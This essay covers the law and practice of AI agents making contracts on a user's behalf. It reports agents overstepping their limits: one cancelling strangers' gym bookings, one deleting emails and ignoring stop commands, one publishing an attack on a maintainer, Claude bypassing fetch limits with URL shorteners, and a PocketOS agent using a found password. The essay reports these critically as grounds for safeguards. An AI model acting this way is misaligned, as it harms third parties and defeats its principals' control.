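The most detailed version of the tool route is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in July 2024 and later published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing automated acts. If they haven't, an act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and that person cannot deny the attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

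According to the guide, a court should identify that person by asking who has the strongest link to the act, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and how the parties usually deal with each other. The user doesn't have to know about each step the software takes. In the chairs case, all of this points to the manager's side rather than the company that built the model.

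Article 7 also leaves agency law in place for the humans involved. The software's email counts as the manager's act, and agency law then determines whether her act binds the firm. If a trainee with no power to spend money had set up the agent, the supplier would have to show that the trainee appeared to have that power.

Article 8 limits the rule in countries that choose to include it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but still produce something surprising. UNCITRAL made it optional because many delegates thought existing law could deal with such cases.

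The condition about the user's own expectations may become harder to meet over time. Now that newspapers have reported that an agent deleted a Meta director's emails against her instructions, other users can hardly claim that they never imagined their own agents ignoring an instruction. A court might instead ask whether the user could have expected this particular order at this price, which would be more favorable to the user. The guide gives some support to this second reading, since it tells courts to consider the type of transaction and the circumstances of the particular action.

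### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known judgment on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by computer program. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that kept the exchange supplied with buy and sell orders. Over the next six days, the orders ran down. The exchange's software then classified two customers as unable to cover their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

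That price came from B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had given his program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so it could keep running when it had too few market prices. The normal rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of it. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

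Four of the five judges chose the knowledge of Boonen, the programmer. His program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could only do what he had written it to do. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out their test. Quoine needed to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he acted to take advantage of this. The judges considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was made.

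Boonen passed this test easily. The trial judge had accepted that he never saw trades at the fallback price as a real possibility, and that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running. Quoine pointed to an email he sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the email showed only what he knew after the trades, which was too late to matter. Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

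The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. A price 250 times too high would surely meet that test.

Mance's test seems better suited to AI agents, though the majority had a good reason for its view. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs and accept the results, and a market is hard to run if either side can later argue about what a human would have thought. But the majority's reasoning depends on a programmer who decided in advance how the software would respond, and a language model has no such programmer. If the supplier also uses an AI agent, its developers have never heard of the manager, and the supplier himself may have typed only "answer enquiries and take orders". A court that asked what the developers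 or the supplier knew would nearly always find nothing, however absurd the order was.

UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a user of automated software intends or knows. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but the drafters eventually left the matter to judges. It is also unclear what a court should do if a supplier's agent logs that an order looks like a mistake and then accepts it. Treating the log entry as the supplier's knowledge seems fair, since the supplier also benefits from what the agent does.

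### The chair order by both routes

The table shows how the two routes might deal with five versions of the chair order. In each version, the manager has allowed the agent to ask for holds but forbidden it to buy.

| What the agent sent | Agency route | Tool route |
|---|---|---|
| "Please hold 200 at £60 until Friday" | She authorised it, but it is not an order, so there is no sale | It is her act, but there is no sale for the same reason |
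| The same request, then "Great, thank you" to a reply headed "Order confirmed: 200 chairs, £12,000" | Probably a sale, if the agent used her usual purchasing account | Probably a sale, and article 8 does not help because nothing warned the supplier |
| "We'll take 200 at £60", from her usual purchasing account | A sale, through apparent authority | A sale, with no help from article 8 |
| "We'll take 200 at £60", from a new account signed "AI assistant, enquiries only" | Probably no sale, because she did nothing to suggest that it could buy | It is her act, but article 8 would probably release her |
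| "We'll take 200 at £600", when the catalogue price is £60 | Probably no sale at that price, because the supplier should have checked | It is her act, but article 8 or a mistake rule would probably release her |

The manager should win the original case, in which the agent asked only for a hold. The supplier's misreading was understandable, but a reasonable supplier would know that "hold until Friday" does not normally mean "buy". The result would be less certain if their earlier holds had always become orders. The agent's automatic polite replies are a greater risk to the manager, because "Great, thank you" can turn the supplier's misreading into a contract, much as Achter's thumbs-up did.

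The "enquiries only" signature shows why article 8 matters. In a country without it, the manager would have to argue that no reasonable supplier could take the email as an order, or that this supplier knew about the mistake. Under agency law, the supplier must show that the manager's conduct justified his belief, whereas on the tool route the email is hers from the start and she needs a reason not to be bound by it. UNCITRAL, however, left the burden of proof under article 8 to national law.

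### Where courts, legislatures and regulators stand in 2026

Most of the relevant decisions concern software simpler than AI agents. Apart from the cases above, lawyers most often mention *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. These decisions all support holding the principal responsible, but none involved an agent that broke its principal's explicit limits.

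Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave the clearest statement from an American regulator on 25 September 2026. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports his view that companies describe AI agents as if they were people to avoid liability for results the companies caused. He argued that if someone told a tool to do something and it did, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that audit trails later showed that "rogue" systems had followed their instructions.

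That argument does not cover the PocketOS agent, which broke its written rules. As Brinsa points out, it is also a statement of how the chairman intends to enforce the law, not a rule or a court decision. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for safety, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments. The investigation may show how the agency treats companies that lose control of their agents, but it won't settle whether the supplier can enforce the chair order, because that depends on contract law.

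Proposals in Congress mostly concern the companies that build the models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they don't take reasonable steps to curb their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that possibly nobody would be liable under current law.

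Weil's worry is about intent. The main US hacking statute applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally, and it is hard to prove that anyone intended what an agent did on its own. Contract law avoids this problem because courts judge an agreement by how it looks from outside. So the manager may owe £12,000 if her agent orders chairs she never wanted, but possibly nobody has committed a crime if the same agent breaks into the supplier's price database.

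The most relevant European work deals with consumers. On 15 April 2025, Fellows of the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for lawmakers, adopted model rules on "digital assistants", meaning AI-driven applications used in consumer transactions (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* goes well beyond attribution, covering how firms should design assistants, the terms on which they supply them, the contracts that assistants make and the supplier's liability to third parties. Like the UNCITRAL text, the rules are not binding until a legislature adopts them.

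### Whether strict attribution is fair to consumers

Someone who uses an agent at home to buy groceries usually can't find out what it is likely to do and wouldn't know what to look for, whereas an office manager can at least ask her IT department. The provider may also replace the underlying model overnight. UNCITRAL accepts in its guide that information about how a system works "might not be readily understood" by its user. Its basic principle is that the user bears the risk, but it states this principle for parties that use automated systems in their "trade-related activities", a phrase that doesn't naturally describe household shopping.

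Still, the shop knows less about the agent than the consumer does. It did not choose the agent, cannot read her instructions and earns only its usual profit on the sale. If she could cancel whenever her agent had misunderstood her, she could also cancel any purchase she regretted, because the shop cannot check what she wanted. Shops would probably block agents or charge more to deal with them, leaving careful users worse off because of careless ones.

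Existing law also gives consumers in the EU and Britain some protection when an agent buys something they don't want. They can usually return goods bought online from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. But this right does not cover hotel rooms booked for a particular date or goods made to order, and an agent can easily buy either.

It would be better to separate the sale from the question of who finally bears the loss. The consumer would owe the shop the price unless the shop should have noticed that something was wrong, as under article 8. If the agent was defective, she could then recover the money from the company that supplied it. That company chose the model, sees the same errors across many customers and can spread the cost. UNCITRAL's model law allows for this because it does not affect a user's claims against whoever provided the system, and the European Law Institute's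 interest in supply contracts is consistent with this approach.

However, the claim against the provider has to be worth pursuing. Providers can try to limit their liability in their terms, and few people will go to court over a dozen eggs at $31.43. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad purchase. Until consumers have a cheap way to recover such losses, strict attribution will leave many of them paying for errors they had no practical way to prevent.

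## Deciding what the agent may promise, threaten and assert

The manager will often have to answer for what her agent sends, so the easiest time to prevent trouble is when she decides what it may do. Most people set these limits by choosing the agent's tools, for example allowing email and the web but not the company card. This protects her less than it seems to, because an agent that can send email can write "We'll take 200 at £60" as well as "Can you send a catalogue?"

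An agent can also use a permitted tool in a way that its user never considered. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a message from an OpenClaw agent whose user was fourth on a waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent found that the booking site let it cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, then reported that its user had moved up to third. A rule that only gave the agent permission to use the booking site would not have prevented this.

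### Writing the grant

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes a useful template (OpenAI, 2025). Before a long task, the model and the user should agree which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording this in a form with fields for the allowed tools, constraints on those tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and further details in free text. Every permission should expire, after which the model does nothing until the user confirms a new one.

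For the chairs, the manager might allow email and web browsing until 5 p.m. on Friday, set the maximum cost at £0 and rule out payment pages. Her agent could respect all of this and still write "We'll take 200 at £60", because an email costs nothing to send. The limits on meaning have to go in the free text, for example:

> You may ask for prices, catalogues and delivery times. Ask me before you request a hold or send anything else that a supplier might take as a promise to buy. Never place or confirm an order, and never mention bad consequences for a supplier. State only the facts on the attached list. Judge each message by how this supplier is likely to read it. If you are unsure, ask me.

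The table gives the same grant in more detail.

| | Act freely | Ask first | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Ask for a price, a catalogue or a delivery time | Ask for a hold, give a delivery address, or answer any message that mentions an order | Place or confirm an order, accept terms, pay a deposit |
| Threats | Ask once when a late delivery will arrive | Send a second reminder, or mention a cheaper supplier | Mention lawyers, regulators, bad reviews, withheld payment or closing the account |
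| Claims | State the firm's name and the number of chairs it needs | State its budget, its deadline or a rival's price | Claim charity status or any other discount the firm does not qualify for |

If the agent may never make commitments or threats, the manager has to make them herself. She can still buy chairs or instruct a solicitor, but the supplier will then read words she chose.

The first row is stricter than the original story, where the agent could request holds without asking. It also covers polite replies such as "Great, thank you". Silence needs a rule too. If a supplier writes "I'll put these aside unless I hear otherwise", the agent should tell the manager straight away and not leave the message unanswered.

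She may need a different table for a supplier who knows her. If her holds have always become orders, the supplier might read a request for a price in August as the start of the usual purchase, so the agent should ask her before sending even that.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have proposed more general schemes for how much an agent may do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the chairs, they might look like this:

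| The manager's role | How the purchase might go |
|---|---|
| Operator | She writes to the suppliers, and the agent helps with wording when she wants it |
| Collaborator | The agent gathers prices while she handles the emails, and she can take over its work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and runs the search, and consults her about style and budget along the way |
| Approver | The agent does nearly everything but needs her yes before any risky step |
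| Observer | The agent buys the chairs while she watches, with a way to switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly what the agent's tools let it do. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has email, a browser and a payment card but checks every step with its user has low autonomy and high agency.

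A single level for the whole agent doesn't suit the manager, though. She can be an observer for catalogues and an approver for holds, but she should be the operator for orders and threats.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sorts agents by whose authority they act on. An agent is delegated if it acts under a mandate, which sets out what it may do for someone and which that person can revoke. An agent without a mandate is autonomous. Ferreira calls a delegated agent "symbiotic" if its mandate continues from task to task and it keeps following its principal's situation. An agent that the manager sets up to find 200 chairs is delegated, while one that looks after her office supplies all year may be symbiotic.

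This theory paper has no experiments, but it adds options that the table lacks. Besides acting and asking, an agent can monitor, defer or deliberately do nothing. Deferring would often be best in the chairs example. If two quotes are still due tomorrow, the agent can wait for them before requesting a hold, and the manager may never have to consider the question.

A principal needs both schemes, because one covers how closely she will be involved and the other covers when the agent's authority ends. Neither takes into account how outsiders will read a message. An agent that writes "please hold" and one that writes "we'll take them" could be at the same level in both schemes, so she still needs to classify the acts themselves.

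### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule can sort most commitments and claims into the first two columns. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the probability of a misreading that binds the principal, L is the loss if that happens, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes about ten minutes of the manager's time, worth £5, and getting out of an unwanted order would cost her a £1,500 restocking fee.

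| Act | Probability of a binding misreading | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hold | 10% | £150 | £5 | The agent asks |
| Ask for a catalogue | 0.1% | £1.50 | £5 | The agent acts |

The dividing line is at a probability of £5 ÷ £1,500, or about 0.33%.

Before asking the manager, the agent should check whether better wording would solve the problem. Adding "We have not decided whether to buy" might cut the probability of a hold from 10% to 1%. The expected loss would then be £15, so the agent should still ask, but the manager would be approving a much safer email.

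The rule should also apply to each decision rather than each message. One catalogue request has an expected loss of £1.50, so a hundred have an expected loss of £150, but it costs only £5 for the manager to approve the wording for all of them at once. An agent that is about to write to a hundred suppliers should therefore show her the email first, even though it could send a single copy without asking.

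L should include some of the supplier's loss as well as hers. A supplier who sets chairs aside for nothing loses money even when he has no claim against her. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, its models should prefer methods that disrupt outsiders as little as possible, and counting some of his loss is one way to follow that.

### Where the rule fails

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows the probabilities. This hardly matters for holds, because the agent should still ask even if the 10% estimate is almost thirty times too high. It matters much more for catalogue requests. If the true probability were 0.4% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would be £6 and the agent should ask. The manager would need about 900 catalogue requests in a row without a binding misreading to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.33%, and a small firm might not send that many in ten years.

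Having the agent estimate the probability isn't a good solution. A model that words its holds like orders probably doesn't detect the resemblance, so it will tend to underestimate the risk where the risk is greatest.

The rule also handles rare disasters badly. Suppose one message in 100,000 leads to a £200,000 claim. The expected loss is £2 per message, so the agent never asks. If it sends 10,000 messages a year, there is nearly a 10% annual chance of at least one such claim. A large company can absorb a claim that might bankrupt a small one, yet the expected loss is £2 per message for both. The manager should therefore decide how much her firm could afford to lose and require approval for any act that could plausibly cost more, however unlikely that is.

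Her approval becomes less reliable the more often she has to give it. The rule assumes that asking removes the risk, which is true only if she reads the question. If she catches only a fraction q of the misreadings, asking saves q × p × L. If she catches 90%, asking about a hold saves £135. If she starts clicking "yes" without reading and catches 10%, it saves £15. That is still more than £5, so the agent is right to ask, but £135 of the expected loss remains even though everyone believes somebody checked.

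Because of this approval fatigue, trivial questions cost more than the time they take. Suppose the agent asks about 20 catalogues for every hold, and the manager's catch rate for holds falls from 90% to 60% as a result. That costs her another £45 per hold, or £2.25 per catalogue question, on top of the £5. OpenAI similarly warned in 2025 that if an agent's scope is too narrow to cover trivial actions, users could learn to confirm everything automatically.

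The wording of the question can give the manager a reason to read the message. "Allow the agent to send an email?" only repeats what she already knows, so a better question would be "This supplier may treat the message below as an order for £12,000. Send it?"

### Why threats need fixed rules

This kind of calculation works poorly for threats. The restocking fee limits what a misread hold can cost, but a supplier who feels threatened might do nothing, refuse to deal with the firm again, call a lawyer or warn other suppliers. The agent has little basis for putting a number on any of these.

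Threats often work, which is a problem if the agent weighs risks against benefits. An agent told to get a late delivery by Friday could easily decide that "Deliver or we close our account" is worth the risk. Asking a manager first may not help much, because a busy manager could approve an email that copies in the firm's solicitor without thinking about how it will look to the supplier.

A ban on threats, by contrast, would barely inconvenience her. She probably wants to threaten a supplier only once or twice a year, and she can write that email herself in a few minutes. (A ban on all commitments would make the agent much less useful, since it couldn't even arrange a phone call.) The ban should cover subjects such as lawyers and withheld payment, as in the table, as well as openly threatening language.

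Willison describes a case from February 2026 in which a ban like this might have helped. An account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and linked to it from the discussion, telling him that his "prejudice" was hurting the project. It later posted an apology. Willison notes that some people doubted how autonomous the agent's behavior was, since its anonymous operator could have told it to do this. Shambaugh couldn't tell from the post which was true, and he asked the operator to get in touch so they could work out what had gone wrong.

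OpenAI's 2025 text includes a fixed rule that its models must not act as enforcers of law or morality on their own initiative. This would cover some threats. For example, an agent would seem to break the rule if, without instruction, it threatened to report a supplier to the regulator unless the supplier delivered.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers already train their models on written norms, so the manager's grant adds to those norms. OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists as staying faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, strengthening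 people's ability to act, and acting with care.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the spec broadly similar to the previous one, but one change affects outsiders. The principle on controlling side effects, which in 2025 included sending emails and spending money, used to be a "root" rule that nobody could override. It is now a "user-level" principle, which the user can explicitly switch off. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he relays the view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change still seems wrong for suppliers, because side effects often fall on them and the manager can now waive a protection that was partly theirs.

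Two additions are more helpful. A model should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that may not order chairs shouldn't have a second agent order them. And if a user wants to send an angry email that she may regret, the model can warn her but should let her decide. The 2025 version dealt with cases where the user hasn't asked for a message. A model helping someone with a difficult colleague may suggest what to say, but must never contact the colleague on its own.

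Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is more explicit about outsiders. It separates principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from "non-principals", such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. Claude should also treat instructions in an outsider's email as information. If the supplier writes "Please confirm the order by return", Claude should therefore consider what the manager would want before answering, and ask her when her wishes are genuinely ambiguous.

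Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue. The manager can check whether the agent followed rules, while good character may help more in cases that nobody foresaw. But none of the norms above requires a model to work out whether a supplier will read "please hold" as an order, so she has to address that herself.

She also can't rely on a model to follow them every time. As KIberblick points out, OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic likewise accepts, on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution*, that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.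 Anthropic found minimal real-world impact from the cases it identified, but whoever receives such a form will normally assume that a person meant to send it.

### Enforcing limits outside the conversation

A model can also lose an instruction altogether, as Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent did in February 2026 before it began deleting her emails. According to her posts, which Willison quotes, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

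Yue noticed the deletions and tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

Her limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation, alongside hundreds of emails, and her attempts to stop the agent were also only messages in that conversation. Testing couldn't reveal the weakness because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The manager's instruction to "ask before you request a hold" could be lost in the same way after a long exchange with suppliers.

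The most important limits should therefore be enforced by software, where the model cannot change or lose them. Yue could have given the agent an account that could read her email but not delete it. The manager can use a supplier account that cannot place orders, and a mail system that holds the agent's outgoing messages until she releases them. She can also set the agent's access to expire on Friday at 5 p.m., regardless of what is in the conversation by then.

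These have to be barriers the agent can't get around. In the same report on unintended actions, Anthropic describes Claude using URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The agent at PocketOS found a password that let it do more than its rules allowed. Hiding the "buy" button from the agent may not be enough if the supplier's website will accept an order from the manager's login.

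Software can easily block a payment, but it has more trouble telling a hold from an order. For the "act freely" column, the manager can approve a few exact texts, such as a standard catalogue request, and let the mail system send only those without her. A second model could check the rest. It should see the draft, the earlier correspondence with that supplier and the manager's table, but not the agent's own conversation, so that it doesn't inherit the agent's mistakes. OpenAI uses a separate check before its always-on agents, called "dots", act, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Users can also set custom rules for what their dots may do alone. A second model will misread some messages too, so orders and threats should still go to the manager.

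She needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message. The simplest is a switch on her phone that cuts off its access to email. The switch wouldn't recall emails the agent had already sent, but it would stop the agent from sending the supplier more while she rings him to explain.

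## Showing the other side what authority the agent has

The manager's limits on her agent do little to protect her if the agent breaks one the supplier didn't know about. He sees an order from a firm he has no reason to doubt, and a court may well side with him. She can avoid much of this trouble by telling him, before he relies on anything the agent writes, what it is allowed to agree to.

### How governments do it

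Governments have long sent envoys to negotiate under instructions that the other side can't read. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), an envoy can show his authority by producing "full powers", a document in which his government names him and states what he may do for it, such as negotiate a treaty or bind the government to one. Without this document or other evidence that his government meant him to represent it, his acts have no legal effect unless the government later confirms them.

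Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need a document to show that they can perform any act relating to a treaty, because their office gives them that authority. Without one, an ambassador can only settle the wording of a treaty with the country where he serves. A firm's purchasing email address works much like a foreign minister's title, since suppliers assume that whoever writes from it can buy. The manager could instead give her agent an address that begins with "quotes", which costs nothing and would suggest more limited authority, like the ambassador's.

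An envoy can also sign ad referendum, which means subject to his government's approval. His signature can fix the text, but it commits his country only if the government confirms it. Once confirmed, the signature counts as a full signature, and nobody has to sign again.

Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if an envoy agrees to something his government ordered him not to, the government cannot use those orders to undo its consent unless it told the other negotiating states about them before he agreed.

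Treaty law doesn't govern an order for chairs, and it protects the recipient less in one way. A stranger without credentials can't commit a government, whereas a supplier can sometimes rely on apparent authority. But the reasoning behind article 47 applies well here, because only the manager knows about her limit and she can disclose it in one sentence.

### The foreign minister who said it would be no trouble

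A casual answer from the right person can bind a state. In July 1919 Denmark was seeking recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland. Its envoy told Nils Claus Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen and was confident Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. Ihlen replied that the question would be examined. Eight days later he told the envoy that his government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and made a note of his reply.

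In 1931 Norway occupied part of Eastern Greenland, and Denmark took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In the 1933 judgment, available on WorldCourts, a database of international cases, the judges held by twelve votes to two that the occupation was unlawful. They relied partly on older treaties and partly on Ihlen's answer. In their view he had promised not to obstruct Danish sovereignty, but had not recognised it there and then, because he was talking about the future. They thought it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply binds a country when its foreign minister gives it on the government's behalf, to another state's diplomat, on a matter that is part of his job.

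Norway argued that Ihlen would not have made his promise if he had known that Denmark planned to extend its trade monopoly to the whole island, which would shut out Norwegian hunters and fishermen. The judges thought Norway could have foreseen this. They also refused to let Norway replace an unconditional promise with one with reservations.

An agent should copy Ihlen's first reply and avoid his second. If the supplier asks, "Shall we deliver on Tuesday?", the agent can safely answer, "I'll pass that on to our office manager." "Tuesday is no problem" is just as polite, but it suggests there will be a delivery. Norway stated its condition two years too late, so an agent also has to put any condition in the reply itself.

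### What to tell the supplier

The agent's first message should cover four points: that an AI is writing, whom it acts for, what it can and cannot agree to, and who can confirm a deal. For example:

> I am an AI agent collecting quotes for [firm]. I can ask about prices, stock and delivery, but I cannot place or confirm an order. If we decide to buy, our office manager, [name], will send you a numbered purchase order. You can reach her through our main switchboard.

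The sentence about the purchase order matters most. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) points out that when an agent buys something, the moment of agreement could be the user's original instruction, a standing setting, an automated click or the payment. He advises companies to choose one event as the act of assent and design the system around it. If only a numbered purchase order counts as assent, the supplier has much less reason to treat "Great, thank you" as an order.

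When the agent discusses terms, its wording should show how much remains open.

| Wording | What remains open |
|---|---|
| "I will pass this on" | Everything, since the agent has agreed to nothing |
| "Subject to contract" | Everything, until both sides sign a formal contract |
| "Agreed, subject to our manager's approval" | Only her decision, since the terms are settled |
| "Agreed" | Nothing |

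"Subject to contract" is a standard phrase in English business, and English courts normally take it to mean that neither side is committed yet. A foreign supplier may not know the phrase, so the agent should add "This is not an order." The phrase also leaves the supplier free to sell the chairs to somebody else on Thursday. The manager loses little by this, because under English law she usually couldn't enforce a hold she hadn't paid for. If she needs the chairs kept for her, she should offer a small fee to hold them.

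### When a disclaimer fails

The supplier may never see the disclaimer. The English judge Alfred Denning said in 1956 that some contract clauses would need red ink and a red hand pointing to them to give fair notice. He was talking about harsh terms, but a line in grey type beneath the firm's confidentiality notice also fails to give fair notice. The limit belongs above the request, in the first message. If it first appears after the supplier has accepted an order, it is useless, because the supplier accepted without knowing about it.

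The supplier's own software may also be the only thing that reads the agent's message. Patel argues that a user has a better case than usual against unfair terms if only her agent passed through the checkout page where they appeared. A supplier whose order system dropped the words "I cannot place an order" could make a similar complaint. A court might reject it because he chose the system, but the manager would rather not rely on that. For anything expensive, her agent should therefore ask for a reply from a person.

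Conduct can undo even a prominent disclaimer. If the agent signs itself "enquiries only" but the firm has paid for three orders that it placed, the supplier will reasonably conclude that the agent can place orders. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), two companies had drafted a contract for yoghurt-packing machinery that would take effect only once both had signed it. Neither signed, but RTS went ahead with the work, Müller made payments, and they agreed changes to the plan. The UK Supreme Court held that they had a contract and had dropped the signing requirement by their conduct. So if the manager wants to keep her purchase-order rule, she should not quietly pay an invoice that has no purchase order.

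### The European duty to disclose

In the EU, the first of these four points is now a legal requirement. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop an AI system or market it under their own name) to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT explains that an amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

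The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists AI agents among the systems covered. People who have a direct, two-way exchange with an AI system must be told that it is an AI at the start of the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not cover software that communicates only with other software. Presumably it also does not cover a draft that the manager reads and sends herself, because the AI then has no direct exchange with the supplier.

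Suppliers get this protection as well as users. Greenberg Traurig reads the draft guidelines as requiring an agent to identify itself to third parties it encounters during a task, and requiring a provider to build this in if it can't rule out contact with people. This can apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so an agent that writes from London to a Dutch furniture maker may well have to say that it is an AI.

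The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The duty falls on the provider, not on the manager, unless her firm built the agent. Saying "I am an AI assistant" is enough to satisfy it, but the supplier still doesn't know whom the assistant works for or whether it may buy 200 chairs, so the manager has to provide that information.

### A purchase through Google's payment protocol

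A supplier can't verify an agent's emailed claim that it has permission to place an order, and an agent that orders by mistake could just as easily make that claim by mistake. Payment companies are therefore developing mandates, which are records of what the principal authorised, signed with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether anybody has changed it since.

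Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in. AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

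Suppose the manager has now decided to buy. She tells her agent to order 200 chairs of either of two models, from either of two suppliers, for no more than £12,500, by Friday. Then she goes into a meeting. Based on AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would run as follows:

1. The agent turns the task into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and repeats back to her what it thinks she wants.
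2. A "trusted surface" shows her the mandates. This is a screen run by conventional code with no language model in it, so the agent can't change what she sees. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates with her key.
3. The agent chooses the chairs. The supplier sends back a checkout, signed with his own key, that lists the items, the price and his terms.
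4. The agent fills in the two closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandates against her limits and issues a payment token. The card network may check them too.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. He checks that this is the checkout he signed and that it meets her conditions on models, quantity and sellers.
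7. His payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The supplier and the processor then each issue a signed receipt.

If she stays at her desk, the process is shorter. She looks at the final basket and signs the closed mandates herself, so she doesn't need open ones.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Permitted sellers, items and quantities, the expiry time and the agent's public key | The manager, or the agent's provider on her behalf | The supplier |
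| Open payment | Permitted amounts, payees and cards, and the expiry time | The manager, or the provider on her behalf | The company holding her card details, the card network and the supplier's payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The supplier's signed checkout and its hash | The manager if she is present, otherwise the agent | The supplier |
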